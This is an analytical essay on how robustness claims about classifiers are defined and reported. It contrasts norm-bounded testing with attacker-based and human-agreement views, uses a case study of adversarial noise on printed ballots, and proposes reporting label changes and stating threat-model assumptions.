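Defenders of norm bounds, such as Carlini and colleagues, argue that a model that fails against perturbations limited to 8/255 will almost certainly fail against real attackers, who may not keep to that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticize this approach in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, but they accept its premise that a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. They use this premise to check published results. If a model scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which they call hardness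 inversion, the evaluation contains an error.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers introduced norm-bounded tests as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by changing only background pixels more than two steps from the pen stroke. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier misclassified all of them. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. These changes are so large that any norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, so raising the budget can't protect against them without requiring wrong answers on those images.

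A norm-bounded test can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Even a finding that the model is unsafe holds only if perturbations within the budget preserve the label and the real attacker can produce them.

### Starting from the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers motivated by security should start from a real system and identify what an attacker wants and can do. They sort attackers by the limits each attacker faces.

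| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell the altered input from the original** | No compelling example found |
| **The content of a given input has to survive** | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| **The input has to seem ordinary** | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| **The input has to carry some kind of content** | Spam, or malware that still works |
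| **Nothing** | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can write each message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, since they can deny what they did or keep doing it for longer. But if a subtle attack fails, they can try an obvious one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

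An attacker can even leave the input alone and submit ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier, so Gilmer and colleagues count any such loss as a loss of security. One of the authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a defence improves overall accuracy when

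$$p\times(\text{accuracy gained under attack})\;>\;(1-p)\times(\text{accuracy lost otherwise})$$

One defence of that period broke even only if p was at least 7.1%. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench breaks even with an undefended network when p is only about 1.8%, provided that attackers keep their perturbations within 8/255 and the nominal score reflects correct answers.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make a similar case for text. They complain that researchers mix up several uses of adversarial text, including security, evaluation and data augmentation. They suggest that security research should use security tasks and consider real attackers' goals instead of developing impractical methods. For example, Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter designed to catch deliberately misspelled words, which any reader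 can see and spammers really used.

The AI Alignment Forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* notes that many papers on imperceptible perturbations never really explain why they study them. Small perturbations can be worth studying as an unsolved problem even if no criminal would use them, but a paper with that aim shouldn't present its results as evidence about security.

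### Agreement with people

On another view, a model is robust if it labels the finished input as people do whenever people agree on the label, regardless of the size of the change or whether anyone notices it. Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest works this way, and Tramèr and colleagues' comparison with a labelling oracle rests on the same idea.

The essential constraint is then that the true label stays the same, and a perceptual distance is useful only as far as it predicts this. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) sets a similar requirement for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where an attack must not change the "should-be" output. It adds that few of the attacks it reviewed accounted for this requirement.

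No obvious function can determine whether a change preserves an input's content. As a stopgap, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of changes that people consider harmless, such as background edits and added lines, and keeping some out of training for testing.

### Where the positions conflict

When a change within the budget turns a 3 into a 5, the norm-bounded test still counts "3" as correct, but people would say "5". The test's answer isn't justified here, because its only basis was the assumption that the label hadn't changed.

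Under both approaches, a classifier that reads a stop sign with faint noise on it as "speed limit" is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute that, but they ask whether fixing the error would make the car safer, given that the car must already cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up. Here the two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about whether the model made a mistake and the other about whether the public is in danger.

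Hidden voice commands, which are noises that listeners can't understand but a voice assistant obeys, are a problem for using agreement with people as the standard of correctness. If these noises belong in Tramèr and colleagues' garbage class, the assistant is allowed to respond in any way, including by unlocking a door, which a homeowner would not accept. For such a system, "this is not a command" has to count as a label that people can agree on.

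### Printed ballots

An attack on paper ballots comes closer to having to be hidden than any of the 2018 examples. Many US voters fill in a bubble beside a candidate's name, and a machine decides whether each bubble is blank or marked. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, consider an attacker who compromises a ballot printer and adds noise to one candidate's blank bubbles, so that the machine reads them as votes. Voters handle the ballot first, so the altered bubbles have to look empty. They never see a clean version of an altered bubble, but they can compare the altered one with others on the page.

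Mahmood and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers for this task, and so did *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, the 2026 study with the panel of six election-security experts. Neither study attacked a model from a real voting machine.

In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues found that noise starts to become noticeable at 16/255 on a screen, but they judged the same level imperceptible on paper, where a laser printer imitates grey with patterns of dots. The 2026 study also treats 16/255 as imperceptible to voters, which conflicts only with the on-screen finding.

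The more serious problem is how the 2026 study reached a single figure. Each expert looked at printed examples for four models and chose a limit for each model.

| Model | Limits chosen by the six experts (out of 255) | Accuracy after printing, 8/255 | Accuracy after printing, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SVM (a simple linear classifier)** | 8, 8, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 100% | 58.3% |
| **ResNet-20** | 16, 16, 16, 16, 32, 32 | 100% | 100% |
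| **VGG-16** | 8, 16, 16, 32, 32, 32 | 100% | 100% |
| **CaiT (a transformer)** | 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 97.0% | 54.0% |

The study used 16/255 for every model because it was the most common choice, though only 10 of the 24 choices were for that value. For CaiT, all six experts had set a limit below 16/255. Half of the test bubbles were filled in, and attacks of this size typically changed the model's answer only on blank ones. If all of CaiT's errors were on blank bubbles, it misread about 92% of them at 16/255 but only 6% at 8/255. So by the panel's standard, most of the ℓ∞ threat to CaiT came from noise the experts thought people would notice.

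That doesn't make CaiT safe, because the attacker can choose another norm. Under the ℓ1 norm, five of the six experts accepted a budget of 4 for CaiT. By the same reckoning, printed attacks within that budget made CaiT misread about half of the blank bubbles.

The results also show a weakness in the minimum-test argument. In both studies, VGG-16 misread every attacked blank bubble at 16/255 in digital form but none after printing. The attacker can print a pattern but can't control exactly what the scanner records, so a model's failure on a digital test doesn't prove that this attacker would succeed. An attacker who allowed for the effects of printing might do better, as Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge about their own attacks.

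They also observed hardness inversion. Under a standard attack, the accuracy of one ResNet-20 rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255, which is large enough for the attacker to turn a blank bubble into a filled one. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic had left the attack with no direction to follow. With a different loss function, the attack reduced accuracy to zero at every budget.

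How much robustness an election needs is a separate question from whether people can see the attack. Suppose one candidate leads another by 45% to 43%, and 12% of voters leave the race blank. If the machine misreads 10% of the altered bubbles as votes for the trailing candidate, that candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. The machine also detects two marks on 10% of the ballots cast for the leader and returns them. If 30% of those voters resubmit their ballots unchanged, the leader drops about 1.35 points and loses the election by 44.2% to 43.65%. This example is adapted from Mahmood and colleagues, whose percentages add up to only 93 but give much the same result. A model that reads 90% of altered bubbles correctly would beat every score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and could still let an attacker change the winner.

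The attacker also can't just aim for the highest success rate, because people can notice an attack by its effects as well as its appearance. If voters kept asking for new ballots and having those returned too, officials would become suspicious, however faint the noise was.

Human judgment clearly settles the label of a blank bubble with faint specks, but not that of a light tick or a mark left by a resting pen. Mahmood and colleagues took their labels from an optical scanner that measures how much light a bubble reflects. Human auditors instead try to work out what the voter meant, under rules that vary by state. The researchers call for formal rules on voter intent, models that mimic human perception, and machines that privately warn voters about ambiguous marks. A warning lets voters clarify what they meant while they can still be asked.

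### Reporting label changes

An ordinary robustness score would be much more informative if it came with a few more counts. In a hypothetical test, an attack returns one altered version of each of 1,000 inputs, and people then label all the altered versions.

| | Model gives the original label | Model gives the new correct label | Model gives another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True label preserved** | 700 | – | 200 | 900 |
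| **True label changed** | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

These counts give three different accuracies:

$$\text{nominal robust accuracy}=\frac{700+60}{1{,}000}=76\%$$

$$\text{accuracy against the true labels}=\frac{700+25}{1{,}000}=72.5\%$$

$$\text{accuracy on label-preserving inputs}=\frac{700}{900}\approx 77.8\%$$

The nominal score counts the 60 invariance errors as successes and the 25 correct new answers as failures. Excluding the changed inputs, as Bartoldson and colleagues' adjusted benchmark does, removes both mistakes but also hides that the model was wrong on 75 of those 100 inputs.

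Suppose a second model gets 660 of the 900 preserved inputs right and keeps its old answer on all 100 changed ones. Its accuracy against the true labels is only 66%, but its nominal score, the figure usually reported, is also 76%, so that score can't distinguish the two models.

Even 72.5% is an upper limit on robustness, because a standard attack isn't designed to find invariance errors. An input should count as safe only if the model also withstands a separate search for these errors, such as hand-editing the image, as was done with MNIST digits. The table also assumes that every changed input has a new label, but in a real test some may be unreadable, and those need a separate row.

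People can label a random sample instead of every input, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they check 100 inputs and find that the correct label changed for 10, the share in the whole set could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

### What a claim should state

"76% robust at 8/255" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge it. A usable claim would also state the following:

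- **Who sets the label.** This includes how many people labelled each input, how long they looked, whether they could answer "cannot tell" and how many had to agree. For ballots, it means naming the state's rules or the scanner. If people disagreed about the unaltered inputs, the claim should report that separately.
- **Which changes the attacker may make, and why they preserve the label.** A printer can add noise to blank bubbles but can't erase marks that voters make later. Averaging over both kinds of bubble, as the 2026 table does, can produce a score of around 50% when the feasible attack works almost every time. The reason for expecting an unchanged label might be a human study at that budget, or, for malware, a set of tests of what the program does.
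- **How often the label changed anyway.** The figure needs a sample size, and it should come from the attack and model in question, because attacks on robust models alter what people see more than attacks on ordinary ones. A rating of how edited a picture looks, as in SCOOTER, doesn't supply this figure.
- **Who might inspect the input, and under what conditions.** If nobody will, the claim shouldn't exclude visible changes. If voters will, the evidence should come from people looking at printed ballots, with a separate limit for each model and norm.
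- **What a certificate covers.** A certificate needs a norm, a distance and the share of inputs it applies to, along with evidence that the true label stays the same throughout that distance. It also matters where in the process the distance starts. In the 2026 study, printing and scanning altered the ℓ2 attack's noise by an average of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), which over 2,000 pixels comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.6. The panel's ℓ2 limit was 2. A certificate for every change of up to 2 in the digital file might therefore not cover the image that the scanner produces from the printed page.
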